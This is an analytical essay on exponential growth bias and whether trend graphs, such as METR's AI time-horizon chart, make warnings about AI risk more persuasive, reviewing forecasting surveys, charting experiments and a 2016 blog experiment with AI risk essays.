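One explanation is that people start from the last data point and adjust too little. Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers argued against this in 2013 because people's forecasts for some shallow trends were steeper than the data implied, which adjusting too little cannot explain. They proposed that people have adapted to a world in which many trends level off. Fansher and Adkins (2022) cite this argument in their study of epidemic forecasts. Schonger and Sele also note that most or all real-world exponential processes eventually reach some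 limit.

Whether damping helps depends on how near the limit is. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first almost doubles each period, but follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 200. After ten periods it stands at about 168. A forecaster who extends the exponential correctly predicts 1,024, about six times the true value. Someone with the median α predicts 75, which is too low by a factor of 2.2. If the ceiling is 1,000, the quantity reaches about 506, so the exponential forecast is about twice the true value and the forecast of 75 is too low by a factor of almost seven.

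Damping is therefore a reasonable habit for someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend, but it will mislead them when growth continues for longer than usual. They could instead use Scott Alexander's rule that a trend should last about as long as it already has, which usually predicts more growth.

### Two views of what the bias does to a warning

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that exponential growth bias weakens warnings about AI. In their view, people cannot see how urgent regulation is unless they understand how self-improving AI could shorten the time left. A scenario such as *AI 2027* "feels" unrealistic to people with no intuition for the growth it describes, so they dismiss it more easily. They give this bias as one of three psychological reasons why talk of extinction has not mobilised the public.

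The same bias could also make a graph more persuasive. When a graph already extends the curve, readers can see the result of ten doublings without having to estimate it themselves, and the gap between what they expected and what they see may alarm them.

These views lead to different predictions. If the bias makes people dismiss warnings, readers with a low α should find a scenario of rapid growth less plausible than readers with a high α do, and should find it more plausible after being taught about compounding. If a drawn curve makes up for poor intuition, adding one to an otherwise identical text should raise belief in the scenario, most of all among readers with a low α. Both views could be true, since a graph might offset part of the bias's effect.

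Nobody seems to have run either test with a text on AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on older studies of the bias. They asked people to rate messages about AI but did not connect the ratings to how well those people judged growth. Their best support is a finding by Banerjee and colleagues that the more people underestimated the spread of Covid-19, the less they followed safety advice and the less alarmed they were when others broke it. This correlation fits the first view, but it may arise because careful people are better both at judging growth and at following advice.

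Levy and Tasoff's study is some evidence against the second. They showed some participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate, which had no effect on the accuracy of their answers. However, those participants had to apply the graph to a financial problem, whereas a reader of an AI forecast can often read the final value directly from the chart.

The bias makes a reader's own estimate much lower than the writer's. The reader may then revise the estimate or decide that the writer is exaggerating, and which they do probably depends a great deal on how much they trust the source. Readers may also reject *AI 2027* for reasons unrelated to growth, such as doubting that AI systems would turn against people.

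### The bias as an argument

Some writers use exponential growth bias to explain why other people doubt their forecasts. In a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to understand the exponential, again*, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared doubts about AI progress to doubts in the early weeks of Covid-19, when many commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although case numbers were already growing exponentially. Extending METR's trend, he forecast that AI models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

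In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) describe the forecast in *AI 2027* that AI and AI research will drive each other forward by 2027, then cite a Professor Bartlett for the claim that humanity's greatest weakness is its inability to understand the exponential function. They give no evidence at that point that the growth will happen. They are more careful elsewhere, where they say that no observation has yet confirmed the idea of an intelligence explosion.

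The experiments cannot support this use of the bias, because the researchers told people to assume that growth would continue. Wagenaar and Timmers asked for the value that a series would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". Levy and Tasoff gave participants an interest rate. Participants' mistakes in working out where that growth would lead don't show whether a real-world trend will continue.

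People can doubt a forecast based on ten doublings for different reasons. Someone who thinks ten doublings would make AI only about ten times better on the chosen measure is showing exponential growth bias, and a good reply is to show that ten doublings multiply the measure by 1,024. Someone else may doubt that ten doublings will happen, perhaps because computing power will become too expensive. Telling this person that humans think linearly does not answer the objection. Ge and colleagues, for example, understood exponential growth and still fitted an S-curve to METR's data.

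Schrittwieser's own forecast came true if the standard is 50 per cent success, at which Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. At 80 per cent success, the longest horizon METR had reported by early May was just over three hours. The forecast met the lower standard because the trend continued, and he could not have known from any fact about human psychology that it would.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

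Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, to forecast METR's 80 per cent time horizon. It did not tell them to assume that the trend would continue. The longest horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives each group's median forecast for the end of 2026, and the year by which each group thought there was a 50 per cent chance of an eight-hour horizon.

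The last two columns of this table extend each group's forecast for 2026. The first of the two adds the same number of hours in each equal period, and the second multiplies the hours by the same factor each period.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast date for 8 hours | Date if growth is linear | Date if growth is exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | April 2029 | December 2027 |
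| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | September 2028 | September 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | July 2028 | September 2027 |

The public, the experts and the superforecasters gave similar forecasts for 2026, all expecting the horizon to at least double in just over eight months, but they disagreed much more about later years. Exponential growth bias cannot explain the public's date of 2037, since even someone who saw the growth as linear would have said 2029. Many respondents must have expected progress to slow sharply, or given little thought to whether their two answers were consistent. The experts also gave a later date than linear growth implies, while the superforecasters' date roughly matched it. These are medians from separate questions, so the comparison is rough.

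On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, more than seven months away. It was 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

The final figure may be much higher. Second-hand reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about 40 hours half the time. If so, and if the ratio between its 50 and 80 per cent horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80 per cent horizon would be about seven hours. All three groups would then have been wrong by a factor of about two, and the experts would have done little better than the public.

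Even this would not show that the forecasters misjudged exponential growth, because a forecaster with perfect arithmetic could still have been wrong by a factor of three by choosing the wrong trend. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every 196 days, as in METR's trend since 2019, it reaches 3.7 hours by the end of 2026, which is close to what the experts and superforecasters predicted. If it doubles every 89 days, as in the trend since 2024, it reaches almost 11 hours. METR calculated both rates for the 50 per cent horizon, and the 80 per cent horizon may not grow at exactly the same speed.

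The survey also found that the public's wider expectations had barely changed. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. When it repeated the question nine months later, the average answer had risen by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but only 0.07 among the public (from 7.18 to 7.25).

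## Experiments on what a graph adds to a message

Researchers have tested directly whether a graph changes what readers believe about subjects other than AI, including medicines, crime, war, climate change and Covid-19. They either gave some people a chart and others a table, a paragraph or nothing, or drew the same data on two kinds of axis. Graphs worked well when readers only had to see which way something had moved, but they did not make claims about a drug more believable.

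### A bar chart and a cold remedy

The best-known claim that graphs persuade people by looking scientific comes from Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University. In 2014 they gave about 60 online workers a short text about a new drug that cut the share of people catching a cold from 87 to 47 per cent. Half of the workers also saw a bar chart of those two numbers. According to a press release, Newswise's *Blinded by non-science*, 96.6 per cent of the people who saw the chart believed that the drug reduced illness, against 67.7 per cent of the others. The groups were small. Ten of the 31 people who read only the text answered no, as did one of the 29 who saw the chart.

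Tal and Wansink got a similar result from 56 students, and the effect was stronger among those who believed in science. In a third experiment they replaced the chart with a chemical formula, which also raised belief. In *Looks like science, must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015), Tal attributed the effect of graphs to people associating them with scientific truth. He compared graphs to scientific jargon, which had led people in an earlier experiment to rate unproven remedies such as shark cartilage as more beneficial. If he was right, Elon Musk's AI graph with no vertical axis could persuade readers about as well as METR's graph.

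Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the chart had helped people see how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking the students, half an hour later, to recall the percentage reduction. But the text gave that number, so a student could remember it without understanding it. Dragicevic and Jansen repeated the chart experiments four times and added a better test of understanding. They asked people to imagine 20 patients who would all catch a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it. For the original figures, the answer is about 11 (20 × 47/87 = 10.8).

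| Replication | Participants | Effect of the chart on belief in the drug | Error in understanding with the chart, as a multiple of the error without it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, from 32 countries | None found | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2 | 164, international | None found | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3 | 176, international | None found | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 4 | 160, United States | Lower belief | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

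In the first replication, 87 per cent of people who saw the chart believed in the drug, compared with 90 per cent of those who did not see it. Dragicevic and Jansen pooled all 623 participants and found that the chart had probably improved understanding a little and had very likely made the drug less convincing. They could not explain the second result. They wrote to ten people who had been unusually sceptical after seeing the chart, and three replied. One thought the reduction was too small for the drug to count as effective, and another suspected a small sample or uncontrolled variables. Perhaps the chart, which had a bar labelled "Control", reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial and made them more critical.

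The original study has also lost credibility because of the record of its second author, Wansink. In 2018 Cornell found that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. Cornell's finding concerned his research in general, so the failed replications are more direct evidence about this result.

For texts about AI, the replications are fairly good evidence against the idea that any chart makes any claim more believable. They are much weaker evidence about how METR's graph affects readers, because a sentence can convey two numbers almost as well as a chart can, but not the horizons and release dates of a dozen models.

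### Charts, tables and prior opinion

Pandey and four colleagues (2014) used more data and asked about contested issues. Fratamico (2014), in *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*, summarised the experiment for a university class. In it, 720 Americans rated how far they agreed with one of three claims: that violent video games do not contribute to youth violence, that lowering the corporate tax rate creates jobs, or that incarceration does not reduce crime. They then read evidence for the claim in either charts or tables and rated their agreement again. Some of the evidence described trends, such as video game sales quadrupling between 1995 and 2008 while juvenile crime fell.

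Charts were about 8 per cent more persuasive than tables among people who began without a strong opinion, but people who began opposed to the claim found tables more persuasive. Dragicevic and Jansen saw a related pattern in their fourth replication, where the chart did worst, relative to text, among people who doubted that a drug company could develop such a drug. Nobody has explained why opponents respond better to tables. They may see a chart as an attempt to persuade them, or they may trust a conclusion more if they have to work it out from the numbers.

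When people answer the same question before and after seeing one-sided evidence, they may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. This should inflate the results for charts and tables about equally, so it is less of a problem when comparing the two.

The result suggests that a trend graph about AI would help most with undecided readers, and that those who already consider AI risk to be hype might take more notice of a table of time horizons. Both groups in the experiment read the same evidence, so the 8 per cent estimates how much the chart format adds to an argument. It does not measure the effect of the argument itself.

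### Graphs of change over time

Nyhan and Reifler (2017), in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*, found much larger effects. They ran three experiments with graphs that contradicted what some people believed. In the first, run in October 2008, 1,000 Americans answered a question about insurgent attacks in Iraq, which had fallen sharply after the United States sent more troops. In the third, run in 2011, about 360 Republicans answered questions about global temperature. One group saw a NASA graph covering 1940 to 2010, another read a paragraph describing the same rise, and a third saw neither.

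| Mistaken or sceptical belief | Group | Without a graph | With a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in Iraq did not fall | Supporters of withdrawal | 56% | 33% |
| Temperatures have not risen | Strong Republicans | 35% | 12% |
| Temperatures have not risen | Other Republicans | 49% | 10% |
| Global warming is only a theory | Strong Republicans | 50% | 48% |
| Global warming is only a theory | Other Republicans | 65% | 41% |

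These are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants. The paragraph about temperature had no significant effect on either belief. The graph clearly did better than the paragraph on whether temperatures had risen, but Nyhan and Reifler could not detect a difference between the two on whether global warming is a proven fact.

The strong Republicans' responses are the most instructive for AI. Most of those who had been wrong about temperature accepted the correction, but almost none changed their view of global warming. Similarly, readers could accept from METR's graph that AI now completes longer tasks without concluding that AI is dangerous. The graph is even less direct evidence for the last two claims in the argument from trend to risk, about control and harm, than a temperature record is for global warming.

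Graphs may also change beliefs about AI progress less than they changed beliefs about warming. Nyhan and Reifler chose Republicans because they were the people most likely to be wrong about warming, which left a lot of room for correction. Readers who already think AI is improving quickly have less to learn from a graph that shows rapid improvement.

### Correcting growth estimates in the pandemic

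None of those experiments tested whether people understood exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports studies that did, run in March 2020 with American online workers. In the first, people estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days and underestimated the growth by 46 per cent on average. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had not simply failed to notice that there were many cases. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

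The next two studies tried to correct the error. In one, half the participants first read that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than the other half's, and they supported social distancing more strongly (p = 0.019). But correcting the error may not be the only reason for their stronger support, because the instruction also told them how fast the virus was spreading and hinted that they ought to take the growth seriously.

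The last study avoided most of that problem. All participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half estimated it directly, and the other half first made four intermediate estimates at three-day intervals. The stepwise group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high. This group also gave more support to distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). Lammers and colleagues reported the statistical significance of such differences in support, but not their size.

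A writer on AI could use the same technique without a graph. Starting from a time horizon of five hours, five doublings give 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 160 hours, which is about a month of work. Readers who follow those steps may form a higher estimate than readers who see only the starting point and the doubling time. However, the technique might work less well for AI. Earlier attempts to correct exponential growth bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues thought theirs succeeded because people were personally affected by the virus and saw it in the news every day.

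Banerjee and colleagues found only a weak link between the bias and behaviour. The bias in people's paid forecasts explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well they said they followed safety advice, and about 2 per cent of the variation in how acceptable they found it when others ignored such advice. Random measurement error can hide part of a real relationship, but these figures still give little reason to expect that teaching people about compounding would by itself change much. The link may also run in the other direction. *The Coronavirus Exponential*, a preliminary study of public understanding of the pandemic's growth, raises the possibility that worry leads people to learn more about the subject.

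Banerjee and colleagues recommended printing the figures at least alongside the curve, because their participants forecast better from plain numbers than from a graph. Nyhan and Reifler's graph did better than a paragraph, but people in their temperature experiment only had to say whether a line had gone up. People forecasting Covid-19 cases for Banerjee and colleagues had to notice that each value was several times the one before, which is easier to see in the numbers 100, 400 and 1,600 than in three points on a linear chart. A time-horizon graph should therefore work well for showing that AI has improved, but if it stops at the latest model, it could leave readers expecting too little further growth.

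### Linear against logarithmic axes

In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed people the same Covid-19 death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. The logarithmic group had a poorer understanding of how the pandemic had developed and predicted its course less accurately. The two groups also differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred. In a summary for a general audience, Romano and colleagues called on the media and government agencies to use linear graphs. Ryan and Evers (2020), who ran a similar experiment a week later, also found an effect on policy preferences.

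*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (Sevi and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect. Sevi and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April 2020 and randomly assigned them to see a linear graph of confirmed cases in Canada, a logarithmic graph of the same cases, or no graph. They thought the linear graph conveyed a clear message of crisis and the logarithmic one looked much less dramatic, but support for confinement did not depend on which of the two people saw.

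Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Romano and colleagues plotted deaths, which are more alarming than cases. They also asked about worry and a range of policies, so the choice of axis had more chances to show an effect than in a study focused on confinement. Existing opinions may also have mattered. Lammers and colleagues cite a poll from late March 2020 in which one in four Americans opposed social distancing, so American support could still grow. If most Canadians had already accepted confinement by early April, a steeper line could hardly have persuaded many more.

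The Canadian study could also have missed a small effect on support. With about 830 people in each group and support between 50 and 80 per cent, chance alone can produce a difference of four or five percentage points, so a real change of three points would often have gone undetected. The results are therefore compatible with the axis having a clear effect on understanding, some effect on worry and little effect on support for a major policy.

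Studies also disagree about whether a logarithmic axis helps people make predictions. Romano and colleagues found that it made predictions worse, whereas *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that it made them better, at least for growth of about 31 per cent per step, and that predictions no longer depended on the range of the vertical axis. If the growth rate is constant, the line is straight and easy to extend by eye, but reading a value off the axis is harder. The point halfway between 1,000 and 10,000 on a logarithmic axis stands for about 3,200, but a reader used to linear charts will probably guess 5,500. News charts make this worse by labelling only the powers of ten. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues added small unlabelled marks between the powers of ten in their own test charts to help readers.

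Real epidemics also slow down, and a graph with a logarithmic axis can then look reassuring too early. Suppose total deaths stand at 10,000 and double every three days, so there are about 2,600 new deaths a day. Later they stand at 40,000 and double every six days. The line is now half as steep, but there are about 4,900 new deaths a day.

For AI, the choice of axis probably has its largest effect on what readers expect. Even if a logarithmic axis helps them extend METR's line, they may not realise that another centimetre means AI going from tasks that take people days to tasks that take weeks. It is uncertain whether the choice of axis would affect concern about AI, because the results for Covid-19 conflict.

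### Why a graph might persuade

These experiments suggest four ways in which a graph could make a message more convincing, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Result to expect if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The graph conveys information better | Readers describe the trend more accurately, and become less concerned if they had overestimated it | Strong for temperature, weak for the cold remedy |
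| The graph lends scientific authority | An irrelevant graph or formula works just as well, and understanding does not improve | Four failed replications |
| The graph makes the claim easier to process | Readers finish sooner or remember more, and a clearer text works just as well | Little sign of it for temperature |
| The graph makes the change look steeper | The same data cause more concern on a taller chart, although readers report the same numbers | Mixed results for Covid-19 |

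The explanation with the most support is that graphs give better information. Nyhan and Reifler's graph corrected a specific mistake about temperature. People who saw it took about as long as people who read the paragraph and differed little from them in what they recalled, which counts against ease of processing. However, these participants had all passed an attention test. In an earlier experiment that Dragicevic and Jansen describe, people compared two quantities about as accurately from a table as from a bar chart, but faster from the chart. Ease of processing could therefore matter more for someone skimming an essay on a phone than for someone answering a survey carefully.

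Dragicevic and Jansen proposed a way to detect persuasion that does not come from better understanding. Researchers would measure belief and understanding in the same people, using comparable units. If the graph raised belief much more than understanding, something other than understanding must have contributed to the change in belief. This could be the graph's apparent authority, how easy it is to read, or the steepness of its curve, so the test needs a second step to separate these causes.

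Researchers could test how graphs persuade by showing readers that AI progress has been slower than they assumed. If graphs persuade by informing readers, this one should make them less worried, but if graphs persuade through authority or ease, it should still make readers more inclined to accept the accompanying warning. Changing the chart's height while keeping its linear axis and labels would then isolate the effect of steepness, because the information stays the same.

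The axis experiments do not isolate the effect of how large a change looks. A logarithmic axis makes exponential growth look less steep, but Romano and colleagues found that it also made the data harder to understand, so either change could have affected people's worry. Tal and Wansink came closer by showing some students a version of their bar chart whose axis did not start at zero, which exaggerates the difference between the bars. This had no significant effect, but with 56 students in the whole experiment, they could have detected only a very large one.

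In practice, a graph's information is often hard to separate from its steepness. Nyhan and Reifler's second experiment, in February 2011, used a graph of the number of Americans with jobs, which had risen from 129.3 million to 130.3 million in a year. The graph greatly reduced the number of people who thought that jobs had fallen or stayed the same. However, the rise was less than 1 per cent and would have looked flat on an axis starting at zero, so any axis that made it visible would also make it look steep.

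### What differs between infections and AI

Pandemic studies are the closest evidence on exponential growth and concern, but people could soon check a forecast about the virus. Lammers and colleagues asked about five doublings that would take 15 days. Five doublings of METR's time horizon take about 18 months at the recently reported rate of 3.6 months each, and nearly three years at the long-run rate of seven months. Over a period that long, a reader can reasonably wait and see, or may forget the graph.

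METR's time horizon is also a less settled measure than case counts. Case counts depended on how many people health authorities tested, but everyone agreed on what an infection was. Experts still disagree about whether the time horizon measures general ability, and few lay readers have any sense of what an increase from five hours to ten would mean for them. People could already see infections causing illness and death in other countries. Staying at home was an obvious way to slow the spread, whereas a reader alarmed by METR's graph has no equally obvious way to respond.

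Global warming resembles AI risk more closely in some ways, because the worst harms lie in the future and action depends mostly on governments. But Nyhan and Reifler asked people about recorded temperatures over the past thirty years, and the graph came from NASA. METR's measurements are less familiar than temperatures, and the most alarming part of many AI graphs is a forecast. None of the graphs in these experiments continued past the last measurement, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether readers believe the projected part of a curve as readily as the measured part.

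## The 2016 Slate Star Codex experiment with AI risk essays

In September 2016 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read an essay and answer questions about AI risk. Some read Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution*, which warns about AI and is built around a graph of human progress. Average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and Urban's essay did about as well as three others. But Alexander compared whole essays, so the curve's effect cannot be separated from that of the rest of the essay.

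### Design

In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, Alexander wrote that he was trying to write a persuasive essay on AI risk and wanted to know whether an existing one was better, and whether such essays work at all. He invited everyone to take part, especially people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid. Each participant read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date.

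| Last digit | Essay | Form, going by readers' and authors' comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Tim Urban, *The AI Revolution* | Humorous, with many graphs and drawings |
| 2 or 3 | Scott Alexander, draft of *Superintelligence FAQ* | Questions and answers |
| 4 or 5 | Lyle Cantor, *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI* | Academic, about a fifth as long as the others |
| 6 or 7 | Michael Cohen, *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* | Jokes and pictures |
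| 8 or 9 | Sean Carroll, *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* | 733 words, not about AI risk |

Birth dates have nothing to do with opinions on AI, so this method works about as well as drawing lots. Carroll's piece was a placebo essay, a text unrelated to the claim under test. Its readers went through the same routine of reading and answering, so one can subtract the effect of that routine from the results for the other essays.

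In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Alexander said he hosted all five essays on his own site and removed the authors' names. Afterwards, 67 per cent of readers had no idea who had written their essay, 23 per cent had a vague guess and about 10 per cent were fairly sure. He disguised Urban's essay less well, as one reader noticed that it still linked to his other pieces. Seventy per cent of readers said they had finished their essay, and another 22 per cent said they had read at least half.

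Before the experiment, Alexander chose one question as his main outcome: "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 10. About half of them, selected by the first letter of their surname, took a pretest before reading. Alexander didn't give the other half a pretest because he worried that people would remember their first answers and adjust from there. The two halves responded in the same way, so he combined them.

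### The participants

According to one commenter's count, 3,627 people took the first survey. They were mostly regular readers of a blog that often discussed AI risk. About 2 per cent had never heard of the debate, 38 per cent knew a little about it, and 60 per cent knew it at least fairly well. Some had already read Urban's essay, and a few who commented had worked in machine learning. Alexander described the group as heavily selected for liking his writing, and one participant wondered whether the experiment would give the same result if "someone less beloved" ran it.

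Among people with only a little familiarity, concern rose by 0.8 points, against 0.5 for participants as a whole. Alexander thought the difference too small, given the size of the group, to show that newcomers had changed their minds more than anyone else. But the overall average includes the newcomers. If 38 per cent of participants rose by 0.8 points and the average for everyone was 0.5, the rest rose by only about 0.3:

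(0.5 − 0.38 × 0.8) / 0.62 ≈ 0.32

On these rounded figures, the less familiar readers moved about two and a half times as far as the others. Alexander did not report a direct test of this difference. The essays may have told the less familiar readers more that they did not know, or those readers may have started out less concerned and had more room to rise. Either way, the average for this sample may understate how far an essay would move the general public.

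### How much of the rise came from the essays

The 0.5-point rise compares answers before reading with answers afterwards. Answers can go up for reasons other than the essay, such as spending time on a survey about whether AI is dangerous. The effect of the AI essays is the rise among their readers minus the rise among placebo readers:

effect = (essay readers after − essay readers before) − (placebo readers after − placebo readers before)

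The groups should have started with the same average concern. If they did, each AI essay's effect is the difference between its group's average after reading and the placebo group's. All five averages were between 5 and 6, so no AI essay group averaged more than one point above the placebo group. Alexander found a statistically significant difference between the AI essays and the placebo, but none among the four AI essays.

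The size of the effect depends on how much the placebo group's concern rose. The next table shows three possibilities, assuming that the 0.5 covers all participants and that the five groups were equally large.

| Rise among placebo readers | Rise among readers of AI essays | Effect of the AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Alexander concluded that reading a long essay on AI risk changed people's overall opinions by about half a point. On these assumptions, that estimate is right only if people who read the placebo essay hardly changed their opinions.

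In a comment on Alexander's results, a reader called PedroS gave the share of each group whose concern had risen or fallen. The last two columns here are calculated from his figures.

| Essay | Towards concern | No change | Away from concern | Towards minus away | Difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 63.5% | 29.3% | 7.2% | 56.3 | 11.4 |
| Alexander | 63.4% | 32.1% | 4.5% | 58.9 | 14.0 |
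| Cantor | 61.9% | 33.6% | 4.5% | 57.4 | 12.5 |
| Cohen | 64.3% | 31.4% | 4.3% | 60.0 | 15.1 |
| Carroll (placebo) | 50.4% | 44.1% | 5.5% | 44.9 | – |

Nearly two-thirds of Urban's readers moved towards concern, compared with half of the people who read about simulated universes, a difference of 13.1 percentage points. The share who moved away from concern was also 1.7 points higher among Urban's readers, so the net effect was 11.4 points, or about one reader in nine.

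PedroS did not explain his method, and his figures do not fit the main question well. If they covered only the answers about concern, the average rise would have been about 0.55 points even if everyone who moved had moved by a single point. Alexander mentioned people who jumped by 3 points or more, so the average should probably have been well above the 0.5 that Alexander reported. PedroS may have combined the answers to several questions.

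Even so, his count suggests that much of the rise did not depend on reading an AI essay. If placebo readers had changed their answers at random, about as many would have become less concerned as more concerned, but he counted nine times as many who became more concerned. Some people may have felt that they were expected to change their answers. One participant, sconn, admitted feeling obliged to give at least somewhat higher scores after reading, to avoid seeming "unacceptably unswayed by argument".

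The placebo was also an imperfect comparison. Carroll's essay was far shorter than the AI essays, the longest of which was about 20,000 words long. Some readers recognised it as the placebo, and one of them repeated the answers they remembered giving before. Others didn't, and Alexander kept getting comments asking what the essay had to do with AI risk.

The placebo essay was not entirely neutral either. Carroll disputed the argument that humanity probably lives in a computer simulation, which gave a reader called Marie a new reason to doubt that people could simulate human-level intelligence. Another reader said the essay had lowered their estimate of AI risk by a lot. If many placebo readers repeated their old answers or became more sceptical, the gap between the groups overstates how persuasive the AI essays were.

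### Answers to the specific questions

Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument for AI risk, again on a scale from 1 to 10.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 | +0.2 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 | +0.4 |
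| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 | +0.4 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 | +0.3 |

Every change except the change of zero was statistically significant, but these too are before-and-after changes. Alexander considered human-level AI this century and the jump to superintelligence within a year the weakest claims because they had the lowest scores. He said the argument does not strictly depend on either.

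The scale ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so a score of 5.7 does not mean a probability of 57 per cent. A commenter called switchnode pointed out that someone who chose 1 might have meant 14 per cent, 1 per cent or zero. On the questions switchnode checked, between 15 and 20 per cent of respondents had chosen one of the two ends of the scale. Anyone who began at 10 could not show an increase.

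A growth curve is most relevant to the first question, about timing. Answers to it rose half as much as answers about whether AI would turn hostile. If Urban's curve had worked as a forecast, his readers should have moved further on this question than the other groups. Alexander saw little sign that any essay worked better than the rest on any particular step, although the data were noisy. The question could also miss changes in expected timing. A reader whose estimate for human-level AI moved from 2070 to 2040 could give the same answer both times, since both dates fall before 2100.

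The lack of differences surprised Alexander, because the essays had emphasised different steps. He suggested that people who became more convinced in general might have raised all their answers together. A reader called Salem thought instead that the essays had worked by bringing AI risk to mind, and that their arguments had made no difference. That would explain why Cantor's essay did about as well as texts five times as long. The experiment cannot rule out Salem's explanation, because placebo readers had only the survey questions to remind them of AI risk, while the others had also read a whole essay about it.

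One commenter found four people in the published data who gave the highest score to human-level AI arriving this century, to its turning hostile and to its defeating humans, yet rated their own concern at 1 or 2. They were four out of thousands, but they show that a person can accept most of the argument without being worried by it. Another reader suggested that these four may have trusted researchers to deal with the problem, because respondents were told to answer the question about hostility assuming that nobody made any particular effort to prevent it.

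### One month later

About a month after the first survey, Alexander's *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* asked the same people to answer again without reading anything new. Average concern had fallen about 0.2 points from its level just after reading, leaving roughly two-thirds of the original rise. All four AI essays still did significantly better than the placebo. The results for people who had known little about AI risk were noisier but looked similar.

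Cantor's readers lost more of their concern than readers of the other essays, which Alexander attributed to noise. A commenter, Sonata Green, objected that Cantor's group was now further from the other essay groups than from the placebo group, so if the gap from placebo was significant, the larger gap should not be noise. This is a good objection if the groups are about the same size. Alexander could have replied that one essay has to come last, so a gap picked out after seeing the results needs a stricter test, but he did not answer the comment.

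Only 2,347 people, or 65 per cent, took the second survey, and those who returned may have differed from those who did not. Participants could also read the other essays and several hundred comments during the month. One participant barely remembered the assigned essay, but a short story recommended in the comments had made a big impression. If placebo readers picked up arguments for AI risk this way, the gap between them and the other groups would have narrowed even if the essays' effect had lasted.

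### What readers said about Urban's graphs

It is uncertain whether any of the AI essays besides Urban's contained a growth curve, but Cohen's probably did not rely on one. Commenting as "Coco", he said Urban's essay had been his first real introduction to AI risk and had put him off, especially its opening section on exponential growth. He wrote his own because none of the introductions he could find satisfied him.

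Urban's curve of "human progress", which has no units, annoyed a reader called Deiseach. She asked how many units Newton's law of gravitation was worth, and whether the count included ending slavery or only scientific discoveries. She said she would have stopped after two paragraphs if she had come across the essay on her own. She thought the graph was there to make the argument look scientific. Some psychologists have proposed that graphs persuade people in this way, but this one had the opposite effect on her.

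Other readers criticised a graph of computing power. Alex Zavoluk noticed that it showed an exponential curve on a logarithmic axis, which implies faster-than-exponential growth, and thought this sounded wrong. The description matches Kurzweil's chart of computing power, on which the upward bend is deliberate. Autolykos made the more serious objection that a straight line would have fitted the data better. Autolykos held a ruler to the screen, made a separate prediction and did not change opinion, despite mostly agreeing with Urban's conclusion.

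Some readers also objected to the extrapolation. One, caethan, called it mindless because Urban assumed that the trends were exponential without showing it, and found the essay "anti-persuasive". Dr Dealgood disputed Urban's idea that progress could shock a time traveller to death. He argued that people in Melanesia had reacted fairly calmly when they suddenly encountered aircraft and radios in the Second World War.

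A reader called Unirt, who had hardly thought about AI risk before reading Urban's essay, defended it and went on to look for more serious texts. Unirt agreed that the graphs had obvious problems but said that these "couldn't obscure the main points". Adam, who had studied machine learning and developed military technology, said he rolled his eyes at people who pointed to the far end of an exponential curve as a warning. He still believed that such curves persuade lay readers, but he was guessing about other people and had not finished the essay.

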